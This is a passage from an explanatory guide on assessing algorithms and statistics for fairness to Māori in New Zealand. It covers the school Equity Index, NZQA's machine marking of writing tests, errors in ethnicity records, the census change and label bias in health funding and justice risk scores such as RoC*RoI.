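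These conditions also affect school results, so an analyst has to adjust for them to find out how much of the education gap they explain. NZQA publishes results for three groups of schools, sorted by the barriers their students face. University Entrance rates in 2025 were 72.9% where barriers were fewest, 52.5% in the middle group and 29.6% where they were greatest. The 43-point difference is nearly twice the gap between Māori and Europeans, so family circumstances could plausibly explain much of the ethnic gap. They don't appear to explain all of it, because between 2019 and 2025 the ethnic gap shrank from 25.2 points to 22.9, while the gap between the top and bottom school groups stayed at about 43.

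School averages can't show how much of the gap would remain between Māori and European students from similar families, because a disadvantaged student may attend a well-off school. Estimating this requires data on each student's family income, parents' qualifications and housing, added to the analysis one at a time, as Teng and colleagues did for deaths. Here too, adjusting for income can remove part of the inequity from the result.

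### The Equity Index

The three groups of schools come from the Equity Index, a statistical model that estimates how far socio-economic barriers hold back a school's students. A higher number means greater barriers. According to Education Counts' *The Schooling Equity Index*, the model uses 37 variables from de-identified records in the IDI, and the ministry has based equity funding on it since January 2023. The index replaced a system of ten deciles, which ranked schools using five census measures of the areas their students came from. Using an early version of the index, Education Counts found that schools in the same decile could have very different shares of disadvantaged students.

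The Ministry of Education recalculates the index every year. A school whose number reaches a threshold receives

equity funding = students in Years 1 to 15 × the rate for the school's index number.

The government raised equity funding by 50%, or $75 million, in its 2022 Budget, according to the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER). *Dumping deciles*, in the Otago Daily Times, forecast that this funding would still make up less than 4% of school funding, compared with an average of 6% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

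The formula the model uses to turn 37 variables into one number is harder to establish. Dulcich searched the Ministry of Education's website for hours before requesting the exact equation in *Formula for Computing Equity Index from 37 Variables*, and the request was only partly successful. Education Counts describes the variables as associated with socio-economic barriers, but doesn't make clear whether ethnicity is one of the variables. An assessor should ask for the current list of variables and their weights, since the ministry warns that its older design papers may not match the version it adopted.

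Whether or not ethnicity is an input, an assessor can test the index by comparing the results of Māori and other students at schools with the same index number. If Māori students do clearly worse, the index underestimates the barriers they face, and schools with many Māori students may be getting too little money. The cause could be a missing variable or something that happens inside the schools. If the results are similar, adding ethnicity would improve the index very little.

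### How the same pass rates can hide biased marking

Exam marking can be tested more directly, because someone can mark the same paper again. Pass rates alone are not enough. In this invented example, 1,000 Māori students and 1,000 others sit a test, and a machine marks it:

| Students | Deserve to pass | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 750 | 75 (10%) | 25 (10%) | 700 |
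| Māori, if errors are equal | 600 | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 580 |
| Māori, if errors are unequal | 640 | 96 (15%) | 36 (10%) | 580 |

The percentages are shares of the students who deserved to pass or to fail. In both cases the published pass rates are 58% for Māori and 70% for the others. If the error rates are equal, the machine treats both groups alike, and the gap comes from what the students could do on the day. The published gap of 12 points then understates the true gap of 15. If the error rates are unequal, the machine fails 15% of the Māori students who deserve to pass, compared with 10% of the others. Telling the two cases apart requires a second, trustworthy mark for each script.

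The overall rate of agreement with that second mark isn't enough either. Suppose that 600 Māori students deserve to pass, and the machine wrongly fails 90 of them and wrongly passes 10 of the other Māori students. It has made 100 errors and is right 90% of the time, as in the case with equal errors, but it has failed 30 more Māori students who deserved to pass.

### Machine marking of the national writing test

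New Zealand students who don't meet the literacy and numeracy requirements can't receive any NCEA certificate. RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026) reported that about 5,000 Year 13 and 10,000 Year 12 students were in that position at the end of 2025. School News reported that 77% of Māori students failed the numeracy test, compared with about 54% of all students. The figure for all students matches NZQA's results for May and June 2024. More than half of Māori students also failed reading and writing. According to NZQA's *NCEA Co-Requisite Assessments* (2026), 81.1% of students at the schools with the fewest barriers passed writing in 2025, compared with 47.5% at those with the most.

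NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* explains that schools wanted results sooner so they could help students before the next attempt. In 2025, NZQA used a commercial model for machine marking, which together with other changes brought results forward by three and a half to four and a half weeks. In May 2025, 43 experienced markers re-marked 20,128 responses without seeing the machine's scores. NZQA reported that the markers and the machine gave exactly the same mark 64.9% of the time, and it released the agreement results by question and marking criterion.

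NZQA's own model took over the live marking in May 2026. Its developers trained it on essays that people had already marked. Each student writes two pieces, and the model gives each piece a score from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure.

Two NZCER reviews of NZQA's automated text scoring model compare results for Māori and other students. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, used scripts from May 2025 and found exact agreement with human markers of 73.9% for Māori and 74.4% for non-Māori. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, examined 9,223 responses from Māori students and 23,140 from others in the live marking of May 2026. Exact agreement was 80.7% for Māori and 79.1% for non-Māori.

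Dong and Darr also used a baseline in the way this kind of assessment requires. Human markers gave Māori students slightly lower average marks than other students, and the reviewers checked whether the machine widened that gap:

| Task, May 2026 | Gap in human marks | Gap in machine marks | Added by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, question 1 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Week 1, question 2 | 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.017 |
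| Week 2, question 1 | 0.097 | 0.107 | 0.010 |
| Week 2, question 2 | 0.093 | 0.121 | 0.028 |

The additions are each less than three hundredths of a mark, but they all widen the gap, by about a fifth on average. The two reviews together cover three rounds of tests with four tasks each, and the machine's gap was the wider one in nine of the 12 comparisons. That pattern could still be chance. It is a reason to keep measuring, but not to withdraw the model.

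Neither review gives the shares of Māori and other students whom the machine wrongly passes or fails, though these figures matter most to a student. NZQA nevertheless tells the public that the model scores students "equitably" across ethnic groups. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the machine agrees with human markers about as often for Māori as for others.

The choice of scripts also limits the result. NZQA had people re-mark about 30% of scripts, mainly those close to the pass mark and those where the model had low confidence. Errors on these scripts are the most likely to change a result, but re-marking them can't show the error rate among all students. Dong and Darr suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts. A sample of that size would be useful for the country as a whole but too small to measure the wrongful-fail rate for Māori students. If 28% of 1,000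 scripts came from Māori students, as in the May 2026 data, and half of those deserved to pass, the estimate would rest on about 140 scripts. If the true rate were 10%, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 5% and 15%. NZQA would need to sample extra scripts from Māori students.

Human marks are also the label here, and Dong and colleagues say the model appears to have replicated what was already in them. If human markers are too harsh on the way some Māori students write English, a model that copies them will still agree closely with their marks. A panel that included Māori teachers could re-mark a sample to check for this harshness.

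For now, human marking near the pass mark limits the harm from the machine's errors. Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could reduce this marking, or let markers review the machine's score instead of marking blind. Either change would save money. But markers who can see a score may mark closer to it, and NZQA would lose its best evidence of wrongful fails. It should publish the machine's wrongful passes and fails for Māori and for other students before it shows markers the scores.

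## Deciding who counts as Māori in the data

NZQA can publish figures on wrongful fails for Māori students only if it knows which students are Māori. That may depend on which record it uses, because a person's school record, hospital file and census form can list different ethnicities. Even when the records match, an assessor has to decide how to count people with several ethnicities and whom to compare Māori with.

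### Ethnicity or descent

*Considerations for Māori Data Analyses* (McLeod, Harris and colleagues) uses the official definition of ethnicity: the group or groups that people identify with or feel they belong to. A person can have several ethnicities and can give a different answer later in life. Ethnicity differs from descent, which means ancestry. *Action plan for achieving high quality ethnicity data* (McLeod and Harris, 2023) reports that 99% of people who give their ethnicity as Māori also have Māori descent, while 84% of people with Māori descent give their ethnicity as Māori.

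Ethnicity suits most assessments. Hospitals routinely collect ethnicity but not descent. Official records of descent cover only Māori descent, so they provide no matching group of Europeans for comparison. Descent is the better choice for a genetic test, or for an algorithm that helps fill university places open to people of Māori descent. McLeod and Harris point out that colonial assimilation policies cut many families off from Māori culture. An ethnicity rule would exclude some descendants of those families from places meant for them.

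### Asking the question

The health sector's protocols require staff to ask patients "Which ethnic group do you belong to?", accept more than one answer, and ask again at least every three years. Some staff instead guess ethnicity from a patient's name or face, or use a form with different options.

Small changes in the wording of an ethnicity question can change who is counted as Māori. In 1996 the census invited people to tick as many groups as they needed and added options such as English and Dutch. According to McLeod and colleagues, more people then answered by ancestry. Fewer people than expected gave only Māori, and more than expected gave Māori alone or with another group. Analysts following Māori health across that year could not easily tell an improvement in health from a change in who was counted. A hospital that redesigns its admission form can create the same problem in its own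 data.

### Several ethnicities, and the comparison group

*Total response* coding counts people in every ethnic group they name, while the prioritised coding that Teng and colleagues used puts each person in one group, which is Māori for anyone who names it. Both methods count the same number of Māori, but only total response also counts Māori who name European in the European group. About 54% of Māori also name another ethnicity.

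An assessor could also count as Māori only people who name no other ethnic group. That would exclude more than half the Māori population, and McLeod and colleagues say it would be an unusual way to monitor the government's duties, which are the same towards all Māori. One study of drink-driving instead reports people who are both Māori and European separately, which leaves nobody out of the results.

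The hypothetical hospital shows how much the comparison group matters. As before, 12% of its 2,000 Māori patients and 8% of its 8,000 other patients return within 30 days. Suppose the other patients are 6,000 who are only European, 1,000 Pacific patients with a return rate of 13%, and 1,000 Asian patients with a rate of 6%. Suppose too that half the Māori patients are also European.

| Māori compared with | Patients in the comparison group | Their return rate | Ratio |
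|---|---|---|---|
| People who are only European | 6,000 | 7.5% | 1.60 |
| All non-Māori | 8,000 | 8.0% | 1.50 |
| All Europeans, including those who are also Māori | 7,000 | 8.1% | 1.47 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 8.8% | 1.36 |

The last two rows compare Māori partly with themselves, which pulls the ratio towards 1, so McLeod and colleagues reject both. They accept either of the first two. A comparison with non-Māori matches the two parties to the Treaty and needs less detailed data, but the non-Māori group includes Pacific people, whose health is often similar to that of Māori. A comparison with people who are only European measures the gap between Māori and the most advantaged group. An assessor of a small hospital may have to use the non-Māori group to have enough patients.

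The source of ethnicity data can also change a ratio. Petrović-van der Deen, Gibb and colleagues (2024), in *Linkage Error and Ethnicity Information Source …*, calculated the same gaps in the IDI using several sources of ethnicity and several versions of the linked population. The age-standardised ratio of Māori to European rates ranged from 2.88 to 3.21 for lung cancer and from 1.70 to 1.87 for cardiovascular disease. Māori rates were higher under every combination, but the excess cardiovascular disease ranged from 70% to 87%, so a researcher who switched sources between two years could report a large change that never happened.

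### Errors in health records

The National Health Index (NHI) gives every patient a number and stores their age, sex and ethnicity, which most national health datasets then reuse. McLeod and Harris report that the NHI fails to identify 21% of people who say on their census form that they are Māori. Other publications give the undercount as 16%. Both figures are right, and they come from the same comparison of 3.5 million people who were enrolled with a GP in 2018 and had filled in that year's census:

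| | Māori on the census form | Not Māori on the census form |
|---|---|---|
| Māori on the NHI | 386,976 | 27,870 |
| Not Māori on the NHI | 104,952 | 2,978,991 |

The NHI missed 104,952 of the 491,928 people who said on the census that they were Māori, or 21%. It also listed as Māori 27,870 people who had not said so on the census, so its total was only 16% too low. The 16% is the right figure for a count, but the 21% matters more for a programme that offers Māori a heart check at a younger age, because inviting the wrong person does not help someone who was missed. The NHI missed about 30% of Māori aged 20 to 24, and it missed men more often than women. Analysts could link only 64% of the Māori in the GP data to a census form, against 80% of the others, and nobody knows the error rate among the rest.

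McLeod, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Māori Health Monitoring*, reject the idea that a major cause of the undercount is Māori choosing not to identify themselves to health services. Their best evidence comes from audits in which researchers asked patients the standard ethnicity question and compared the answers with the same clinic's files. The audits found many more Māori than the files did, in the same setting, which strongly suggests that the problem lies in how staff collect and store the answer. Reticence may still play a part, since a patient may answer an auditor's form more freely than a receptionist at a busy desk, but in either case the clinic can fix the problem by asking properly.

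### The prison study

Paula King and colleagues at the University of Otago used the IDI to study everyone who spent at least one night in prison between 2018 and 2021. The Department of Corrections, which runs the prisons, had recorded 52% of these people as Māori. In the IDI's core data, which combine records from several agencies, the share was 57%. The Corrections figure was lower in every age group, for both men and women, and for both people serving sentences and those awaiting trial or sentence.

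The researchers then took the prisoners' own answers in the 2018 Census as the standard. Only 34% of the group had given an answer. Of these, 46% had said they were Māori, and Corrections had not recorded 12% of those people as Māori. It had also recorded some people as Māori who had not said so on the census, so the net undercount was 6%, or at least 405 people.

The figure of 405 is a minimum because it probably covers only people with a census answer. If 405 is 6% of the Māori in the comparison, the comparison included about 6,750 Māori, but the university reports that nearly 7,400 left prison in the single year from June 2021. The full number for 2018 to 2021 would therefore be larger, but it is hard to say by how much. Māori made up 46% of those with a census answer and 57% of the whole group, so imprisoned Māori seem to have been less likely than other prisoners to fill in the census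 form. Corrections may also have recorded ethnicity more or less accurately for the two-thirds without a census answer.

King blames Corrections for not following the national standard. A spokesperson told RNZ (*Kaupapa Māori study exposes gaps in prison data and support for Māori*, 2025) that prisoners report and rank their own ethnicities on arrival, and that Corrections has usually published only the first choice. On 30 November 2025, Māori were 52.3% of prisoners by first choice and 56% when Corrections counted every ethnicity prisoners gave. This difference is close to the gap King found between Corrections and the IDI, which suggests that publishing only the first choice explains much of that gap. Corrections planned to publish multiple ethnicities from early 2026.

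RNZ gives the Māori share of the whole population as 17.8%. On that basis, and without adjusting for age, the Māori imprisonment rate was 5.1 times the non-Māori rate when prisoners were counted by their first choice of ethnicity, and 5.9 times when they were counted by all their choices. The second ratio is better because the population figure also counts everyone who names Māori at all.

### When deaths and population come from different sources

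The first of those prison ratios contains an error that also affects health statistics. A rate divides a number of events by a number of people, and it is inaccurate if the two numbers are based on different rules or records for who is Māori.

Suppose a region has 100,000 Māori and 500,000 other residents, and 200 Māori and 500 others die of treatable conditions in a year. The rates are 200 and 100 per 100,000, a ratio of 2.0. Now suppose an analyst takes the population from the census but takes ethnicity at death from a file that lists 16% of the Māori who died as non-Māori. The Māori rate falls to 168, the other rate rises to 106, and the ratio drops to 1.6. Teng and colleagues avoided this by assigning each person's ethnicity first and then following the same people to see who died. According to the review *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies*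 (2023), American researchers usually address the problem by linking records in a similar way.

An easier remedy is to divide by a population drawn from the same health records. During the Covid-19 vaccination programme, officials divided by the number of people who had recently used health services, taking ethnicity from the NHI. This removed the mismatch but left out Māori who had not seen a doctor, which made coverage look too high. The official figure was that 91.3% of Māori aged 12 and over were vaccinated, while a critic, Taonui, put it closer to 85%, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori vaccination stats likely wrong* (2022). Taonui's figure is plausible, because the official population estimate for 2018 had 8.6% more Māori than the health-user population, and a difference of that size would lower 91.3% to 84%. The share of Māori that vaccination teams still had to reach would then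 rise from under 9% to about 16%.

Sometimes the mistake is obvious. Sonder and Ryan note in *Rebuilding Aotearoa's statistical foundation* that reported Pacific access to primary care in South Auckland was over 100% for years. A figure of 91% could also be wrong, but readers couldn't tell from the number alone.

### What misrecording does to a test of the model

Errors in ethnicity data can also hide a fault in an algorithm. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. In the hypothetical hospital, 240 Māori patients and 640 others need home visits. Suppose the model misses 60 of the Māori patients (25%) and 96 of the others (15%), a true gap of 10 percentage points. The hospital's files list 48 of the 240 Māori patients (20%) as non-Māori.

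If the misrecording is random, the model will have missed a quarter of those 48 people as well, so 12 of its errors move to the non-Māori column. The rate for recorded Māori stays at 48 out of 192, or 25%. The non-Māori rate rises slightly, because the group now contains some Māori. The measured gap is

true gap × 640 ÷ (640 + 48) = 9.3 points.

The loss is small because 48 people make little difference to a group of 640.

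Now suppose that the misrecording is concentrated among people who rarely use services. Staff have had few chances to correct the ethnicity in their old files, which also give the model little information. Of the 240 Māori patients, 80 rarely use services, and the model misses 40 of these 80 but only 20 of the other 160. The files list 40 of the 80 rare users as non-Māori but only 8 of the 160 regular users, again 48 in total. The model missed 20 of those 40 and one of those 8, so 21 of the missed Māori patients are counted as non-Māori.

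| Ethnicity records | Missed, recorded Māori | Missed, recorded non-Māori | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 of 240 (25.0%) | 96 of 640 (15.0%) | 10.0 points |
| 20% wrong, at random | 48 of 192 (25.0%) | 108 of 688 (15.7%) | 9.3 points |
| 20% wrong, mostly rare users | 39 of 192 (20.3%) | 117 of 688 (17.0%) | 3.3 points |

The model performs equally badly in all three rows, and the same share of Māori is misrecorded in the last two. An assessor who knew only that 20% of Māori were misrecorded could not tell whether the true gap was slightly or much larger than the measured one. The NHI records young men's ethnicity poorly, so the errors are likely to be somewhat concentrated among the patients a model misses, but no published figure shows how concentrated they are for a particular model.

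Misrecording can also make the gap look larger than it is. If the misrecorded patients were mainly people whom the model handles well, the miss rate among patients still recorded as Māori would be higher than the true rate for all Māori patients. *The physical health and premature mortality of Indigenous Māori following first-episode psychosis* (2024) mentions the 16% undercount and adds that it may lead to underestimates of the differences between Māori and non-Māori. It is sensible to assume this by default, but it isn't certain.

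The hospital can find out by asking patients their ethnicity again. In the concentrated case, among patients recorded as non-Māori, 21 of the 117 the model missed are Māori (18%), compared with 27 of the 571 it flagged correctly (5%). Staff could telephone all 117 and a random sample of the 571. As McLeod and Harris warn, the same inaccurate records may also have been used to train the model, and telephoning patients afterwards won't fix that.

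### The end of the traditional census

Researchers found most of these undercounts by checking agency files against census forms. The census has never been a perfect check. In 2018, only 84.4% of ethnicity data came from that year's forms, and most of the rest came from the 2013 Census and agency files. In 2023, forms supplied 89% of the people in the dataset and administrative records supplied the other 11%, according to Stats NZ's *Technical feasibility* (2024). Lilley's *Changing how we count* (2026) attributes much of the trouble with Māori data to low response and finds that Māori-led partnerships raised participation in some areas.

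In June 2025 the government announced that future censuses would start from administrative records, with surveys to fill the gaps. The *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* would move the next census from 2028 to 2030, and Waatea News reported in March 2026 that it had passed its first reading. Stats NZ had earlier advised, in *MM3003 Proposals for amending the Data and Statistics Act*, that it might have to consider a 2028 census if the law did not change in 2026. Stats NZ also planned to start publishing some population figures, including ethnicity, using administrative records alone in 2026, according to its *Regulatory Impact Statement Modernising the census*.

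The change has advantages. Administrative records can produce new figures every year and don't depend on who returns a form. In 2023 they gave a total population within 0.9% of the official estimate. Lumley (2025) suggests in *Census roundup* that the health system is probably better than the census at recording that a person was there and who they were, but that the answers the census does collect are almost certainly more accurate.

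The second half of that trade-off is the worrying one for Māori data. The Māori count was further from Stats NZ's accuracy standard than the total count was, with the largest differences among older people. The experimental administrative census had no information on Māori descent for 14% of residents, and its sources can't yet supply iwi (tribal) affiliation. It takes each person's ethnicity from the best-ranked source available, so an error in that source remains even if a lower-ranked source is correct. Rhema Vaithianathan, who directs a social data centre at Auckland University of Technology, told the Science Media Centre that most administrative systems lack good data on self-identified ethnicity. McLeod and colleagues raise the same objection in their 2026 paper, and add that linking records works less well for Māori and that the change weakens Māori control over data. Stats NZ acknowledges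 that the ethnicity data need work and says it is improving them with other agencies.

The loss will matter most when an assessor checks local records. The planned annual survey will cover about 3% of the population. Nationally, that could mean some 28,000 Māori, which is plenty to estimate an undercount. In a hospital with 2,000 Māori patients, it means about 60 people. If the hospital's files missed 21% of those 60, the true figure for all its Māori patients could be from about 11% to 31%, so hospitals will have to run their own audits. Anyone tracking a health gap across the change should also calculate at least one year by both methods, so that a change in the population count isn't mistaken for a change in health.

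### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the count. For the hypothetical hospital, with the concentrated errors, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | NHI ethnicity on the day of discharge, with the share of answers less than three years old |
| Coding rule | Māori alone or with any other group, compared with all non-Māori |
| Missing share | Patients with no ethnicity on file, and the share of Māori whom a fresh audit found on file as non-Māori (20%) |
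| Result | Gap in false negative rates of 3.3 points |
| Result under a second coding | Gap of 8.0 points when Māori on any past or present hospital record count as Māori |

The missing share needs its own line because analysts often count people with no recorded ethnicity as non-Māori. In the comparison of the NHI with the census, 75,243 people were counted this way. The "any record" rule follows an Australian study of former prisoners, *Health, Social and Recidivism Outcomes Among People Who Have Been Incarcerated* (2026), which counts people as Indigenous if any of its linked datasets identifies them that way. The rule includes people whom a single dataset would miss, but also some whom a clerk once recorded wrongly.

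If both codings lead to the same verdict, the assessor need not worry much about the records. Here, a gap of 3.3 points might pass but one of 8.0 probably would not, so the hospital should ask its patients their ethnicity again before anyone declares the model fair.

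## Checking whether the recorded outcome can be trusted

Even if the hospital corrects every patient's recorded ethnicity, its test of the model can still go wrong, because the recorded outcome may be less accurate for Māori patients than for others. *Label bias* occurs when the error in a recorded outcome, or label, differs between groups. It can arise because designers predict a stand-in for what they want to know, such as spending instead of illness, or because officials record the same conduct more often in one group than in another.

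### When spending or past visits stand in for need

The best-known example is an American algorithm, described by Obermeyer and colleagues, that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme that gave extra nursing and easier appointments to people with complex illnesses. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

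The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing scores with the number of chronic illnesses in patients' records. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this difference would have raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer on a label that combined costs with illness, the gap in illness at a given score fell by 84%. The true gap may have been larger than the measured gap, since a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

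New Zealand's funding formula for general practice has a similar weakness, although it is a table of payments and not a trained model. The government pays each practice a yearly sum for every enrolled patient. For more than 20 years, this sum depended mainly on age and sex and reflected how often people of that age and sex had seen a GP. Practices received more for patients with a High Use Health Card, which requires at least 12 visits in a year, so a patient who needs 12 visits but can afford only six doesn't qualify.

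Suppose women in their fifties see a GP four times a year on average, so the formula pays for four visits. Māori women of that age need six visits but can afford only four because of the fee. An analyst might try to correct the formula by adding ethnicity or deprivation and estimating its weight from past visits. In the data, Māori women would make the same four visits as everyone else, so the analyst would conclude that they need no extra money. Changing the inputs cannot fix this formula as long as visits are the label.

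The revision announced for July 2026 adds illness, deprivation and rurality to age and sex, but leaves out ethnicity. How much it corrects the label depends on which outcome officials used to set the new weights, and on whether their measure of illness includes people who rarely get to see a doctor. Teng and colleagues found that similar factors did not fully explain the higher Māori death rate, so the new formula will probably still pay too little for Māori patients.

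### Equal conduct, unequal records

Crime records depend on where the police look. In a theoretical model from *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), police search a person when the expected return from the search is at least its cost, c. Biased officers also get some satisfaction, τ, from searching members of one group, so they search those people on weaker grounds:

search if expected return ≥ c − τ, where τ is zero for everyone outside that group.

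An invented town shows how this affects the records. It has 1,000 Māori and 1,000 other residents, and 50 people in each group carry drugs. In each group, 100 people look suspicious enough to have a 30% chance of carrying drugs, 200 have a 10% chance, and the rest carry none. The police search Māori who have at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs, but search other residents only if the chance is at least 30%.

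| | Māori | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People carrying drugs | 50 | 50 |
| People searched | 300 | 100 |
| People caught | 50 | 30 |
| Caught per 1,000 residents | 50 | 30 |
| Caught per 100 searches | 17 | 30 |

A model trained on all residents, with getting caught as the label, would rate Māori as 1.7 times as risky as others. A model trained only on people the police had searched would rate Māori as little more than half as risky as others. Both ratings are wrong, because the two groups behave identically. Biased policing can therefore make a model overstate or understate the risk for Māori, and an assessor has to find out who is in the training data before predicting which. Reoffending scores are usually based on data about everyone released from prison, so they resemble the model trained on all residents. Extra police attention to Māori would make their scores too high.

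### Māori at each stage of the justice system

RNZ gives the Māori share of people police take action against, people convicted and prisoners. For women, the Ministry of Justice's *Wāhine Māori overrepresented in the criminal justice system* (2026) ("wāhine Māori" means Māori women) gives the Māori share of the population, and the Office of the Ombudsman's *Insights briefing for the Wāhine Māori project* (2026) gives the Māori share at the later stages. The ratios below compare Māori and non-Māori rates and are not adjusted for age.

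| Stage | Māori share, both sexes | Ratio | Māori share, women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17.8% | – | 15% | – |
| Police proceedings | 37% | 2.7 | 44% | 4.5 |
| Convictions | 45% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Prison population | 52% | 5.0 | 65% | 10.5 |

Māori women also make up 71% of the women whom courts sentence to imprisonment.

The 37% is the Māori share of police proceedings, which can end in a warning instead of a charge. AUT's *Māori face harsher sentences than Pākehā* incorrectly describes it as a share of prosecutions. Te Ao Māori News (2024) reported that 60% of proceedings involving Māori led to prosecution, compared with 56% nationally. If those figures and the 37% cover the same period, Māori made up about 40% of prosecutions.

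The rising ratios don't prove that each stage is biased. Courts imprison people for serious offences and long records, and these may differ between groups. But small biases can also build up:

ratio in the records = ratio of conduct × ratio of detection × ratio of prosecution × ratio of conviction × ratio of imprisonment.

If two groups behaved identically and each of the four official decisions was 11% more likely to go against Māori, imprisonment would be 1.11⁴ = 1.52 times as common among Māori. A model trained to predict imprisonment would treat that 52% gap as a difference in risk.

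### The 11% difference in prosecutions

The 11% in that example comes from Understanding Policing Delivery, a three-year study by an independent panel with access to police staff and data. Paul Brown, a statistician at the University of Waikato, led the analysis of prosecution decisions, according to New Zealand Police. The study found that being Māori raised the likelihood of prosecution by 11% compared with being European when other variables were held constant, as RNZ reported in *Report finding bias and structural racism in NZ police 'unsurprising'* (2024). Those variables included age, criminal history and gang affiliation, according to RNZ's *A deep dive into police bias* (2024) and Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *The Aura of an Algorithm*. Gang members were twice as likely as others to be prosecuted for the same offence.

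Press reports repeated the 11% figure without giving a margin of error or specifying whether it compares probabilities or odds. If police prosecute 54% of Europeans, an 11% higher probability would mean they prosecute 60% of comparable Māori, while 11% higher odds would mean about 57%.

The police minister, Mark Mitchell, denied that policing is systemically biased. He accepted that there are too many Māori in the justice system, but told reporters to stop blaming the police and argued for helping people much earlier in their lives, according to the NZ Herald. He had not finished reading the report when he said this. Te Ao Māori News' *I would like to know directly* (2025) reported that in June 2025 he told MPs the report was full of "reckons" and the police were "colour blind". Andrew Coster, the police commissioner when the report came out, accepted that there was work to do, but said the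 research couldn't show how much of the remaining gap the police could control.

Coster's point is reasonable. Two assaults with the same offence code can differ in the injury to the victim or the strength of the evidence, and if such details differ on average between Māori and Europeans, part of the 11% has another explanation. But "reckons" is a poor description of a statistical analysis of the police's own decisions, and Mitchell's experience as an officer can't rule out a gap of this size. If an officer prosecutes 60 of 100 Māori suspects and 54 of 100 comparable Europeans, nobody would notice the gap from any one decision.

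The 11% could also be too low, because criminal history and gang affiliation partly reflect earlier police decisions. If police once charged a Māori teenager where they would have warned a European one, he now has a criminal history. A model that compares him with Europeans who have the same history doesn't count that earlier difference in treatment as bias. A study by the advocacy group JustSpeak avoided part of this problem by using 2013 data on people without a record. It found that first-time Māori offenders were 1.7 times as likely as Pākehā to end up in court, according to RNZ's *Justice system called 'fundamentally racist'* (2020). The two studies differ in date and method, so criminal history may not explain the whole difference between 1.7 and 1.11.

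The same question applies to drug cases. Māori make up more than a third of the 500 or so people whom police charge each month with using or possessing drugs. The police told the NZ Herald that ethnicity isn't a factor and that the main influences are criminal history, age and the severity of other offending at the time. The Drug Foundation replied that police discretion itself produces inequitable outcomes. Both could be right if officers follow criminal records consistently and those records are unequal. Rapana, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *Indigenous people in Aotearoa New Zealand are overrepresented in cannabis convictions*, also found a difference in court, where Māori men facing cannabis charges had 1.56 times the odds of conviction.

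### Sentences for the same alcohol reading

Most offences have no objective measure of seriousness. Drink-driving is an exception because the police measure the alcohol in a driver's breath or blood. In *Same Crime*, Plum, Neubert and colleagues (2025) used the IDI to study 10,599 first-time drink-drivers convicted for offences between 2008 and 2013. All were aged 20 to 69, had never appeared in court before, faced no other charge and pleaded guilty. Of these, 2,250 had Māori as their only ethnicity and 8,349 had European as theirs.

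Nearly all of them received a fine. But 9.9% of Māori and 3.3% of Europeans received a community-based sentence, such as community work or supervision, which is more serious. Plum and colleagues then made the groups more alike one step at a time:

| Characteristics held equal | Odds ratio, Māori to European |
|---|---|
| None | 3.19 |
| Alcohol level, type of test and driver's licence | 2.60 |
| Also sex, age and children | 2.36 |
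| Also employment, earnings and benefits | 2.04 |

The published standard error puts the last ratio between about 1.5 and 2.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Poverty is more plausible, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Plum and colleagues acknowledge that some offenders may have asked for community work because they couldn't pay a fine. If that were the main reason, the gap should be smallest among people with more money. It was larger among people on higher incomes (2.35) than among those with no income (2.00), and larger among people not receiving a benefit (2.46) than among those receiving one (1.67). Unpaid fines from earlier infringements could still matter, because, as Plum and colleagues also acknowledge, the data don't show them.

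Location explains some of the difference in sentencing. The 13 courts that used community sentences most often dealt with 28% of the Māori drivers and only 8% of the Europeans. In those courts, 18% of Māori and 6.2% of Europeans received a community sentence, and the adjusted odds ratio was 2.39. In the other three groups of courts it was between 1.2 and 1.6, with wide margins of error. The method partly creates this contrast, because the researchers ranked courts by a rate that included their Māori sentences, so a court that was harsh towards Māori would tend to rank high. Even so, a label for a national model is wrong if the same reading leads to a fine in one town and supervision in another, whatever the judges' motives.

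Chua and Plum (2026), in *Testing judicial fairness when the facts are the same*, repeated the work with readings from 2005 to 2019. They first reweighted the European drivers so that the group had the same mix of characteristics as the Māori drivers. Then they compared only people who matched exactly. The European rate of community sentences rose from 2.4% in the full sample to 4.5% with reweighting and 4.6% with exact matching, while the Māori rate was 7.9%. The remaining odds ratio was 1.7 to 1.8, so it is hard to dismiss the original result as a product of one period or method.

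The findings show how two people with similar conduct can leave court with different records, and a risk score may use those records years later. Because none of these drivers went to prison, the findings aren't evidence of whether judges imprison Māori more readily.

### RoC\*RoI

The Department of Corrections has used such a score, RoC\*RoI (risk of reconviction and risk of imprisonment), since 2001. It is the estimated probability that a person will be both reconvicted and imprisoned within five years of leaving prison or starting a community sentence.

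According to Johnston's *Assessing risk of re-offending*, the formula has about 35 weighted inputs, including sex, age at first conviction, the number and seriousness of offences, and the time between offences and between prison terms. Corrections classes scores below 0.3 as low risk, from 0.3 to just under 0.7 as medium, and from 0.7 as high. The score influences who enters rehabilitation programmes, how closely staff supervise people and what the Parole Board decides. It is one of several considerations, alongside tools such as DRAOR, which probation officers use to reassess people over time. Staff can override the score with good reason.

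The label records a sequence of events in which a person offends, someone reports the offence or the police detect it, the police prosecute, a court convicts, and a judge chooses prison. Only the offending is the person's own conduct. Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Algorithmic bias in justice* (2019) that the data show reconviction, not reoffending, and that the justice system's own biases contribute to the difference.

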